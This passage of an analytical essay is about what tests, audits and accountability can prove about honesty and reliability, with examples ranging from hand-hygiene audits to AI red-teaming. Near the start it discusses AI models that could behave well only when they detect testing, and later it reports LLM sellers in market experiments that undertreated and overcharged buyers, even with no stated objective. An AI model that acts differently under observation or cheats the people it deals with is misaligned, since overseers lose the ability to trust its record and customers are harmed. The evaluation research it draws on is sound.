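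*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. If a method of attack is equally likely to work on safe and unsafe models, a failed attempt is no evidence about the model's safety, even if the method usually succeeds. But if an attack has a 90 per cent chance of working on an unsafe model and a 10 per cent chance of working on a safe one, a single failed attempt is about as strong evidence of safety as the ten clean shifts at the till were of honesty.

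These tests are also weaker when harmful answers are rare. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is equally likely beforehand to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, this result raises the probability of the lower rate from 50 per cent to about 93 per cent. If the two possible rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the probability of the lower rate rises only to about 56 per cent.

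*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of the cashier problem. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't show that the model behaves well everywhere, because a model that behaves well only under test would produce the same results. The proof holds whether the model is scheming or training has merely tied good behaviour to the usual format of test questions. Santos-Grueiro still thinks tests are informative about behaviour under the tested conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and experiments are needed to find out how often models can distinguish them.

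### Skill and the mix of tasks

People and systems can also fail while doing their best. Suppose a diagnostic system reads 98 per cent of routine scans correctly and 60 per cent of unusual ones. A hospital tests it on its own scans, of which 90 per cent are routine, and it scores

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

A specialist clinic buys the system because of this score. Half of the clinic's scans are unusual, so the system gets only 79 per cent of all the clinic's scans right. Errors rise from about 6 in every 100 scans to 21, although the system has not changed.

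Engineers call the mix of tasks a system is given in use its *operational profile*. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use this idea to assess AI models that read hazard warnings from saved pages of the European Chemicals Agency's website. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with more than one. At those rates, it would fail about 9 per cent of the time if four-fifths of the pages had a single statement, and about 34 per cent if four-fifths had more than one. These figures are rough, because all 30 failures came from three substances that the model got wrong every time.

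The clinic could have predicted its 79 per cent from separate scores for routine and unusual scans, but not from the 94.2 per cent alone. A system that was right 94.2 per cent of the time on both kinds would have had the same test result, and would have scored 94.2 per cent at the clinic too. Similarly, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random. The predictable one is often easier to use. If the clinic's staff can recognise unusual scans, they can send those to a radiologist and rely on the system for the rest.

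Reweighting scores works only for kinds of task that someone has already measured. An untested scanner may produce images unlike those in either group, and then we would have no score for those images to include in the sum.

### Why sanctions cannot supply skill

Suppose a doctor reads scans as well as this system does, and her hospital starts charging her £180 for every mistake. If she was already trying her best, she will still misread 40 per cent of the unusual scans. A penalty can change what people choose to do, but she can't choose to recognise a disease she has never learned to recognise.

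But she can choose which scans to read. Her expected penalty is £3.60 for a routine scan and £72 for an unusual one, so if she earns £50 per scan, she will accept the routine ones and decline the unusual ones. Her success rate will rise to 98 per cent with no gain in skill, and the hospital will have to find someone else to read the unusual scans. A good record made under strict liability may come from an easier mix of tasks, so anyone who relies on it should ask which tasks the person turned down.

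Penalties can improve skill indirectly, as when a health code makes cooks learn to store chicken properly, but learning takes time. The garage owner already knows how to fit good brake pads, so he could become honest as soon as his customers start checking. If performance improves as soon as the penalty rises, with the same tasks and no new help, at least some of the earlier failures were probably due to unwillingness, including lack of effort.

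### When there have been no failures

Some records contain no failures. When surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, of a simple formula now known as the *rule of three*. After n trials with no failures, where n is above about 30, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent.

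The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each trial fails with probability r, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, and smaller when r is higher.

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits in later decisions out of caution may make bad decisions, and recommends using whatever else they know. If thousands of other surgeons have done the same operation safely, a newcomer's hundred cases without a death don't suggest that she loses three patients in every hundred.

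But even a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures when a system is used heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends calculating the expected number of failures for language models by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. Kaur calculates an upper limit of 0.57 per cent for a model that gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts. At that limit, the expected number of harmful answers to a million similar prompts would be 5,700.

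The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. In the chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs, so the rule gives a limit of about 3 per cent. But those runs covered only nine substances, ten times each. If a model that reads a page correctly once will nearly always do so again, there were in effect only nine trials, and the exact calculation gives a limit of 28 per cent. Test prompts for AI models often come in families of near-copies, which causes the same problem. Kaur shows that 520 prompts in families of 25, with only a modest correlation within each family, carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

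More trials can solve that problem, but they can't make up for different conditions. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of task and handles every other kind perfectly. That kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of the tasks from which testers draw, but half of the tasks in real use. A test of 300 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of the bad kind. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 per cent, while the system would fail users half the time. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. Likewise, three hundred clean shifts on camera put the cashier's rate of theft on camera below 1 per cent, but an opportunist could have the same record and steal on a fifth of his shifts off camera.

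A known difference in the mix of tasks is easier to handle. If 300 clean trials included 30 unusual tasks, the limit on the failure rate is about 10 per cent for unusual tasks and about 5 per cent for a workload split evenly between usual and unusual tasks. The 5 per cent limit is much weaker than the 1 per cent that the whole test seemed to justify, but it applies to the work the system will do.

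### What the model leaves out

Unlike most people, the garage owner cares only about money. Klein and Leffler exclude honesty by assumption. Becker allows for it, but only as "law-abidingness", one of many influences he combines into a single variable. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking even if nobody pays them extra for it.

We can add such motives by letting m stand for how much a person would dislike cheating even if nobody ever found out, in the same units as the gain. The person then behaves if

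pL + m ≥ g

When customers find out half the time, pL is £90, so a garage owner needs only £10 worth of conscience to resist a gain of £100. When nobody can find out, he needs the full £100. The honest cashiers are those whose m exceeds the temptation, and the rest are opportunists. Honesty "everywhere" therefore means honesty at the stakes faced so far. Someone who has never taken £100 from an unwatched till might still take £10,000, so the conditions of a record should include the size of the temptation.

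The formula also assumes that honest people are never blamed. If a customer wrongly accuses an honest garage with probability q, and the owner loses L either way, he saves only (p − q)L by being honest. With L at £180, p at 1 and q at 0.5, he saves £90. An owner without a conscience will then cheat even though his customers catch every fraud.

Finally, m may change with the conditions. Supervision might strengthen it by building good habits or, as Baier and O'Neill suggest, weaken it by making people feel distrusted. Suppose an unwatched owner has an m of exactly £100 and is honest. His customers start to check a quarter of his work, which raises pL from zero to £45. If he resents the checks and his m falls to £50, the total drops to £95, and the checks have caused him to start cheating.

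## Laboratory experiments on contracts, liability and reputation

The garage owner who began to cheat when his customers started checking his work was imaginary. To find out whether real people react the same way, experimenters have to change how accountable people are and keep everything else the same. They can do this in a laboratory in an afternoon, with small sums of real money.

### The trust game

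*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes a well-known experiment, the trust game, that removes accountability altogether. Two strangers each start with $10. The first mover decides how much of her money to send, the experimenters triple it, and the second mover decides how much to return. If both care only about money, he will return nothing, so she will send nothing. But both would gain if she sent $10 and he returned $15, because she would finish with $15 and he would finish with $25.

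Berg and colleagues designed the game to exclude reputation, contracts and threats of punishment. Each pair played only once, and nobody, including the experimenters, could find out who had made which decision. The second mover was therefore almost entirely unaccountable.

According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partners had sent. Glaucon's view therefore held for fewer than half of them, at least when they could take no more than $30. First movers lost about 50 cents on average. According to *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006), people who trusted also lost money on average in many later experiments.

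In a second version, new players first read a summary of what the original 32 pairs had done. Senders gave only slightly more than before, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46, so they now made a profit. There were only 28 pairs, and the rise in repayments was borderline statistically significant. If the rise was real, knowing how other people behave can make us more trustworthy even when nobody can hold us to account.

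### When accountability backfires

In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan describe experiments in which people first dealt with a partner under a binding or non-binding contract, and then had to continue without it. Trust fell sharply when a binding contract ended, but held up better after a non-binding contract, which the partner could have broken.

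Malhotra and Murnighan attribute this to what people thought had caused the earlier cooperation. Those with binding contracts credited the contract, while the others gave more credit to their partner. The manager should reason the same way about a cashier who has worked only in front of a camera. The binding contracts prevented partners from showing that they could be trusted, though they may not have made anyone less trustworthy.

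Control can also change how people behave while it is in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points and let him pass any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double the number passed. The principal first chose whether to leave him free or force him to pass on a small minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, agents passed on about 25 points on average if the principal left them free, and about 12 if she imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it forced the least generous agents to give more, which made up for what the others held back.

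Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed it, it revealed nothing about the principal's opinion of the agent, and agents gave considerably more. In the garage model's terms, being distrusted lowered *m*, the owner's dislike of cheating. The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times (2012) and again found that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh its benefits. Falk and Kosfeld restricted what agents could do and did not review what they had done, so their result is stronger evidence for Baier's point about discretion than against holding people to account afterwards.

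In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck tested how the likelihood of enforcement affects whether people keep contracts. In their experiment, a first mover chose whether to enter a contract, and a second mover chose whether to perform it. A second mover who broke the contract had a low, medium or high chance of having to pay for the breach. People kept their contracts more often when that chance was low or high than when it was medium.

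Suppose a customer gains £20 from an honest garage and loses £100 to a dishonest one, unless a court makes the garage refund her. If the court does so 10 per cent of the time, she should go to a garage only if at least 82 per cent of garages are honest. If it does so 50 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to 71 per cent. But if a cheat gains £100, and has to repay it with £50 in costs when he loses in court, cheating still earns him £25 on average at 50 per cent enforcement, though it loses him money at 90 per cent. Medium enforcement therefore makes customers less careful without making cheating unprofitable. Under weak enforcement, customers have to look for honest partners, which gives people a reason to be honest.

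### Sellers who know more than their customers

A driver whose car breaks down can usually tell afterwards whether the garage fixed it, but not whether it needed all the work on the bill. Economists call such services *credence goods*. Medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are other examples. A mechanic can cheat by doing too little to solve the problem (*undertreatment*), doing more than the problem requires (*overtreatment*), or billing for a more expensive job than the one he did (*overcharging*).

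Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied contracts, liability and reputation with 936 students. Each customer had either a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Sellers posted prices for two treatments. The cheap one cost them 2 points to provide and solved only small problems, while the full one cost 6 and solved both. A customer who bought had to accept the treatment and price the seller chose after diagnosing the problem. Solving it was worth 10 points to the customer, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds.

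The experimenters switched four features of the market on or off, which made 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions:

- Under *liability*, the seller had to solve the problem.
- Under *verifiability*, the seller had to charge the price of the treatment actually supplied.
- With *reputation*, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but couldn't see how those sellers had treated anyone else.
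- With *competition*, customers could choose among the four sellers and were not simply assigned one.

If everyone were selfish, sellers without liability or verifiability would always supply the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Customers assigned to one seller would foresee this and stay away. In theory, either liability or verifiability would solve the problem completely. Reputation alone would not help, because everyone knew which round was last, so the argument about a firm's final sale would apply.

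The table gives the results in per cent. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with large problems who got the cheap treatment, and overtreatment is the share of buyers with small problems who got the full one. Overcharging is the share of buyers who needed and got the cheap treatment but paid the higher price. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. A dash means the rules made that fraud impossible.

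| Rules | Market | Customers who bought | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Over-charging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 45 | 53 | 6 | 88 | 18 |
| None | Reputation | 63 | 56 | 6 | 62 | 27 |
| None | Competition | 73 | 73 | 8 | 79 | 13 |
| None | Both | 85 | 64 | 10 | 62 | 14 |
| Verifiability | Basic | 50 | 60 | 5 | – | 16 |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60 | 38 | 12 | – | 30 |
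| Verifiability | Competition | 88 | 53 | 13 | – | 34 |
| Verifiability | Both | 93 | 36 | 19 | – | 46 |
| Liability | Basic | 82 | – | 3 | 75 | 84 |
| Liability | Reputation | 76 | – | 8 | 70 | 72 |
| Liability | Competition | 99 | – | 6 | 70 | 92 |
| Liability | Both | 98 | – | 13 | 66 | 96 |
| Liability and verifiability | Basic | 82 | – | 3 | – | 81 |
| Liability and verifiability | Reputation | 76 | – | 7 | – | 71 |
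| Liability and verifiability | Competition | 98 | – | 12 | – | 88 |
| Liability and verifiability | Both | 99 | – | 9 | – | 93 |

Liability had by far the largest effect. In the basic market, it raised the share of customers who bought from 45 to 82 per cent and efficiency from 18 to 84 per cent. Without liability, customers earned an average of 1.00 point a round, less than if they had never bought anything. With it, they paid slightly more but earned an average of 2.12 points.

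However, the computer enforced liability by preventing sellers from supplying the cheap treatment to a customer with a large problem. Sellers faced no threat of a lawsuit or a fine, so the experiment shows how valuable a perfect guarantee is to customers, but not how well the threat of a penalty deters sellers. Sellers under liability could still overcharge, and they did so almost as often as before. In the basic market they overcharged 75 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent without liability, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

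Verifiability lets a customer confirm which treatment she received, but not whether it was the one she needed. A mechanic who leaves the old parts in the boot, for example, proves that he replaced them, but not that they needed replacing. Verifiability failed because sellers usually chose prices that made one treatment more profitable than the other. At prices of 6 and 8, the most common in the basic market, a seller earned 4 points from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the full one. Prices 4 points apart would have made the two equally profitable, but only about 4 per cent of offers under verifiability had this gap.

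How often sellers cheated depended on how much they could gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) report that sellers under verifiability undertreated every customer with a large problem when both treatments were priced at 8 and cheating gained them 4 points. When the cheap treatment was priced at 4 and the full one at 8, cheating gained them nothing and they never undertreated anyone. However, they gave the full treatment to 38 per cent of customers with small problems, although this also earned them nothing extra. Envy may explain this, because the cheap treatment would have left the seller with 2 points and the customer with 6, while the full one left each of them with 2.

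Even in the basic market with no rules, 27 per cent of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A similar share always supplied the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. The simple model's split between opportunists and honest cashiers therefore roughly describes these students, although many were somewhere in between.

### Why reputation did so little

When there were no rules, letting customers recognise sellers raised the share who bought from 45 to 63 per cent. Overcharging fell, but undertreatment, which hurt customers most, stayed about the same. Sellers' earnings rose, but customers' did not. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made customers too trusting.

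Reputation had worked much better in experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran. In their markets, every customer needed high quality and could see after buying whether the seller had supplied it, so customers always detected cheating. In the credence goods market, a seller who supplied the cheap treatment for every problem still satisfied customers whose problem was small. Customers also couldn't directly detect overcharging, because they didn't know which treatment they had received.

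Suppose half of sellers are honest and always supply the right treatment, while the other half always supply the cheap one. By Bayes' rule, a customer whose problem has gone away after one visit should think the seller is honest with a probability of two-thirds. In a market where every customer needs high quality, the same experience would rule out a dishonest seller. Customers in the basic market with reputation met each seller only about four times in 16 rounds, so they had few chances to learn more.

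A lack of shared information among buyers is a less likely explanation, because Huck and colleagues found that it made no difference whether buyers knew how a seller had treated everyone or only how she had treated them. Reputation also seems to have helped more when sellers could not overcharge. Under this condition, called verifiability, undertreatment fell from 60 per cent in the basic market to 36 per cent when customers could both recognise sellers and choose among them. If the explanation is that buyers struggle to detect cheating, star ratings should be better at keeping Uber drivers polite than at stopping them from taking a slightly longer route through a city the passenger doesn't know.

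### Language models as sellers and buyers

The economist Alexander Erlei has run similar markets with AI models in place of some or all of the people. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same costs and values, with four sellers competing for four buyers in a single round. The AI players were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

Consider a buyer who expects the worst. With no rules, she assumes that the seller will supply the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Since this solves her problem half the time, her expected payoff is

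0.5 × 10 − price = 5 − price

At a price of 3, the buyer expects 2 points, more than the 1.6 she gets by staying out. At a price of 4, she expects only 1, so she should stay out. Under liability, the seller has to solve her problem, so she gets 10 points minus the price. She can then pay up to 8 points and still do better than by staying out, even if she is sure the seller is selfish.

Without liability, the AI buyers behaved as if they expected sellers to be selfish. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of rules and seller instructions. In markets where every player was an AI model, every buyer bought when there was liability and none did when there wasn't. Some of the missed trades would have gone well, because sellers prompted to care only about fairness or about the two players' total payoff mostly chose the right treatment in markets with no rules. But the buyers couldn't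 see those instructions, and the prices were too high for a buyer who assumed the seller was selfish.

Erlei also had people buy from AI sellers, with real money at stake. With no rules, 66 per cent of human buyers approached a human seller, but 44 to 50 per cent approached an AI seller. When liability required the seller to solve the buyer's problem, this gap disappeared, with about 78 per cent approaching each type of seller.

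The reluctance was justified. With no rules, the AI sellers always chose the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, while only about 30 per cent of human sellers planned to cheat at least one of their four customers. Human buyers earned about 1.85 points each in the market with human sellers and 0.9 or less in the market with AI sellers. But this is not a fair comparison of human and AI honesty, because these AI sellers were instructed to care only about maximising the seller's payoff and the human sellers were not. Claude also showed a substantial tendency to cheat when its prompt stated no objective, although it was asked to find a strategy for playing the game.

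The prompt for one version of the AI seller included data from 300 choices by human buyers. Under verifiability, this version set prices of 4 and 8, at which a seller earns the same from either treatment. These prices are a fairly good sign of honesty in a human seller, and 67 per cent of human buyers approached the AI sellers that set them, about as many as approached human sellers under verifiability. These AI sellers then supplied the cheap treatment every time. The buyers had relied on a rule of thumb that people with nothing to gain by cheating usually won't cheat, which failed for this model.

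In a further experiment, human sellers could delegate their decisions to the model, and most did. Each seller played in six markets, and in three could also choose the model's objective. With no rules in place, 80 per cent of buyers bought when they could see which objectives the sellers had chosen, compared with 66 per cent when they couldn't. Sellers whose AI aimed to maximise the total payoff attracted the most buyers. But when every AI seller had the selfish objective, telling buyers so reduced the share who bought from 70 to 56 per cent.

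Disclosure therefore partly substituted for liability. Human sellers, such as mechanics, can't publish their motives in this way. In the experiment, the disclosed objective was always the real one and the model mostly acted on it, but a real buyer would need someone to check both.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the AI-only experiment with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. In single-round markets with no rules, buyers again stayed away unless sellers were instructed to maximise the total payoff. Those sellers charged so little that they lost money. Verifiability also brought in every buyer when sellers had no stated objective, but these sellers cheated them.

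Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most buyers entered the market. The table shows how often customers with large problems got the cheap treatment in markets with no rules. The human figures come from the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

| Sellers | Undertreatment without reputation | Undertreatment with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% |
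| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the total payoff | 6% | 3% |

Reputation had only small effects on honesty, partly because the AI buyers responded to low prices and did little to punish sellers that had cheated them. When sellers were selfish and buyers could recognise them, the four buyers together earned an average of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never buying anything.

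The sellers' instructions mattered far more than reputation. One sentence in the prompt changed undertreatment from almost universal to rare. A record of honest dealing by GPT-5.1 under one set of instructions would therefore have been a poor guide to its conduct under another, even with the same market, customers and prices. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But anyone relying on an AI seller's record should find out what instructions it had at the time and whether it still has them.

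### Which kinds of accountability improve judgement

In these markets the sellers knew the right treatment and only had to choose it. Many jobs also require judgement, and accountability might make people think harder or merely be more cautious. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In most of the experiments, researchers told participants they would have to justify their opinions to someone.

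Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if people don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached their judgement than how it turned out.

Without these conditions, accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience believes tend to move towards that view, because it takes less effort than working out the answer. People who have committed themselves to a view tend to look for arguments that they were right. A doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a senior colleague may think more carefully if she doesn't yet know the colleague's opinion. If the questions come after she has told the patient, she may just defend her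 diagnosis.

Even well-designed accountability helps only with some mistakes. It reduces errors caused by inattention, but it doesn't help people who lack the necessary knowledge, such as a statistical rule they have never learned, just as the fine in the simple model couldn't help a doctor recognise an unfamiliar disease. It can also increase errors that come from using too much information. When experimenters asked people to predict a student's grades from a mix of useful and irrelevant facts, those who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant facts more weight. They were trying harder, but they assumed that everything they had been told was important.

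These findings support O'Neill's call for informed judges and Habryka's warning about audiences. They also apply to organisations that use AI. For example, if a radiologist will have to justify her decisions, she should know this before she sees the AI system's answer, and her reviewers should ask how she weighed the evidence, not only whether she agreed with the system. Other experiments have tested directly whether accountability stops people from relying too much on automation.

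### Small stakes and perfect enforcement

Students in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues earned €14 on average for about an hour and a half. A seller saved 4 points, or €1, by supplying the cheap treatment instead of the full one. In the basic market with no rules, the average seller had about seven customers over the 16 rounds, and about half of them had large problems. A typical seller who never undertreated anyone had therefore turned down an extra euro three or four times. This is some evidence of honesty, but we can't infer from it what she would do for €500.

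Small stakes are less of a problem for comparisons between conditions. Similar groups of students played under different rules, so the large rise in trade under liability almost certainly came from the rule and not from more honest sellers. The share of sellers who cheated is much harder to apply outside the lab. Real mechanics have more to gain and lose than these students, and they also have training and colleagues. To find out how often mechanics cheat, researchers have had to take cars to garages undercover.

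Liability is also less reliable in practice than in the experiment. A court may not be able to tell whether a patient is still in pain, or whether the doctor or the patient is to blame. Diagnosis in the experiment was always correct, but a real doctor may be unsure, and then has a reason to do too much if patients can sue for doing too little. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason overtreatment seems to be a serious problem in medicine, although it was rare in their experiment.

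It is not clear what would count as higher stakes for an AI model. In Erlei's AI-only markets nobody earned anything, so multiplying the payoffs by a thousand would only have changed numbers in the prompt. Experimenters who warn AI agents about penalties face the same difficulty, because they have to test whether the warning changes the agent's behavior without assuming that the agent has anything to lose.

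## Field studies of people and firms when watched and unwatched

Researchers who study people at work can seldom change one thing at a time, so they often have to work out afterwards which change affected behaviour.

The effects of observation, sanction and selection are easy to confuse. A nurse may wash her hands because someone is looking, even if there is no penalty for not washing them (*observation*). She may wash them because she expects a reprimand otherwise (*sanction*). Or her hospital may hire careful nurses and dismiss careless ones, so its nurses wash their hands more than nurses elsewhere, although no individual nurse has changed her behavior (*selection*).

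Each effect ends under different conditions. Good behaviour that depends on observation should stop when the observer leaves. If it depends on sanctions, it lasts while people expect consequences, so it may continue after the observer leaves or stop while the camera is still running. An effect of selection can persist when people move to a new workplace, since a nurse who was careful before she was hired will probably be careful at a hospital that nobody inspects.

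### Being watched

When nurses and doctors don't clean their hands, the reason is rarely a lack of skill. Hospitals usually measure hand-washing by sending auditors to watch. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tested whether the auditors' presence affected hand-washing. The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching. For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a university hospital recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the auditors were.

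Staff used each hand-cleaning dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time and 1.07 for those same visible dispensers the week before. In the few minutes before auditors arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the rise came after they appeared, which suggests they had not simply chosen busy moments to visit. Use rose only in the hallways and did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. The main weakness is that the system counted how often people cleaned their hands but not how often they should have.

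*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an electronic system in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Staff cleaned their hands on 70.6 per cent of the occasions that the system detected while human observers were present, and on 40.3 per cent when none were. The second figure covers all 24 hours of the day, so some of the gap may reflect night shifts.

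Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies that compared routine audits with a less obtrusive measure taken at the same time. The estimated Hawthorne effect ranged from 4.2 to 65.3 per cent, with a median of 35.6 per cent. The studies were mostly small and poorly reported, and none included a full explanation of how the less obtrusive measure had been checked. The effect is almost certainly real on general wards, but the median is not reliable enough to correct a hospital's published figure.

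The effect of being watched also disappears quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind*, a study of two Toronto transplant wards by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, found that an auditor's presence raised hand-cleaning in the nearest room from 3.98 to 9.86 events an hour. The increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found an even faster return to normal in a German intensive care unit. The hospital had promoted hand hygiene for years and had just given the staff extra training. A student observer saw staff clean their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when they should have. From the dispensers' records on other days, Rahe and colleagues estimate a true rate of about 53 per cent. Their estimate may be too high, because they report an average of 3.9 hand-cleanings per patient per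 hour on observed days and 2.6 on the others. That is a third fewer, which would imply a true rate of about 47 per cent.

The amount of disinfectant staff took each time hardly changed when they were not observed. They took about 2.9 millilitres when observed and 2.8 when not, close to the recommended 3. Pressing the lever two or three times takes about a second, and Rahe and colleagues think that people can do it almost without thinking once they have learned how. Another behaviour in the same unit depended heavily on an observer, although everyone knew how to do it.

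The results also depended on who was observing. The student recorded a hand-washing rate of 70 per cent, but a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded between 80 and 85 per cent in the same unit over the years. Staff may have felt more embarrassed in front of the specialist, or expected a bad report from her to have consequences. Purssell and colleagues note that when hand-washing rates fall, managers issue reminders and in some organisations punish people. Even these studies therefore don't completely isolate the effect of being watched.

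Hospitals have tried to avoid the problem by using observers whom staff don't know. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, one auditor described a nurse warning colleagues, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands". Students worked better as observers for about a month, until staff learned who they were. The manager's secret counts of the till had the same weakness. Even so, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* reports that experts widely regard direct observation as the "gold standard", because a trained person can recognise all five kinds of occasion when staff should clean their hands.

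### Inspection weeks

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared what happened to patients admitted to hospital during an inspection week with what happened to those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. The study used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, for patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

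Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If inspections caused the whole gap, they prevented about one death for every 830 patients admitted, or about 290 deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in those weeks. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points, but that interval was also wide.

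The effect is small and the confidence interval nearly includes zero. But Barnett and colleagues also assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times, and the fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5 per cent of the random sets. Patients couldn't have chosen their week, since nobody knew the dates in advance. Hospitals also admitted about as many people as usual, with similar illnesses.

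The reason fewer patients died is less clear. Inspectors focus on things like infection control, but neither *Clostridium difficile* infections nor the other safety measures the researchers examined changed significantly. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School news article, the researchers guess that intense observation made doctors more vigilant in general. Barnett compares this to traffic slowing down when drivers see a police car.

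That comparison combines two of the three effects, because drivers who see a police car also think about fines. Hospitals that do badly in an inspection face penalties and can lose their accreditation. We can't tell from the study whether inspectors with no power would have had the same effect.

In the 1990s, hospitals knew in advance when they would be inspected. According to a Joint Commission summary of research on data from 1995 to 1997, hospitals complied more closely with its standards as an inspection approached, then less closely afterward. They prepared heavily because failing would have meant paying for a follow-up inspection. Inspection reports from those years therefore showed hospitals at their best.

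### Being paid or punished

In rural Rajasthan, the charity Seva Mandir ran small schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away, which happened on 44 per cent of days. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports an experiment in which the charity gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each photograph. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

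The cameras also determined the teachers' pay. A teacher normally earned 1,000 rupees a month, then about $23. Under the scheme, a teacher earned that much for working 20 days, plus 50 rupees for each extra day or minus 50 for each day short of 20, with a minimum of 500. Teachers at 56 comparison schools got 1,000 rupees however many days they worked, though the charity reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence.

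Over 30 months of unannounced visits, researchers found teachers absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent of the time in the others. When visitors found a school open, the teacher was as likely to be teaching in one group as in the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that teaching was at risk of neglect, since the scheme paid teachers for turning up and not for teaching. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Few teachers seem to have cheated. The photographs showed a full day when a visitor had found the teacher missing in only 4 per cent of the cases the researchers could compare.

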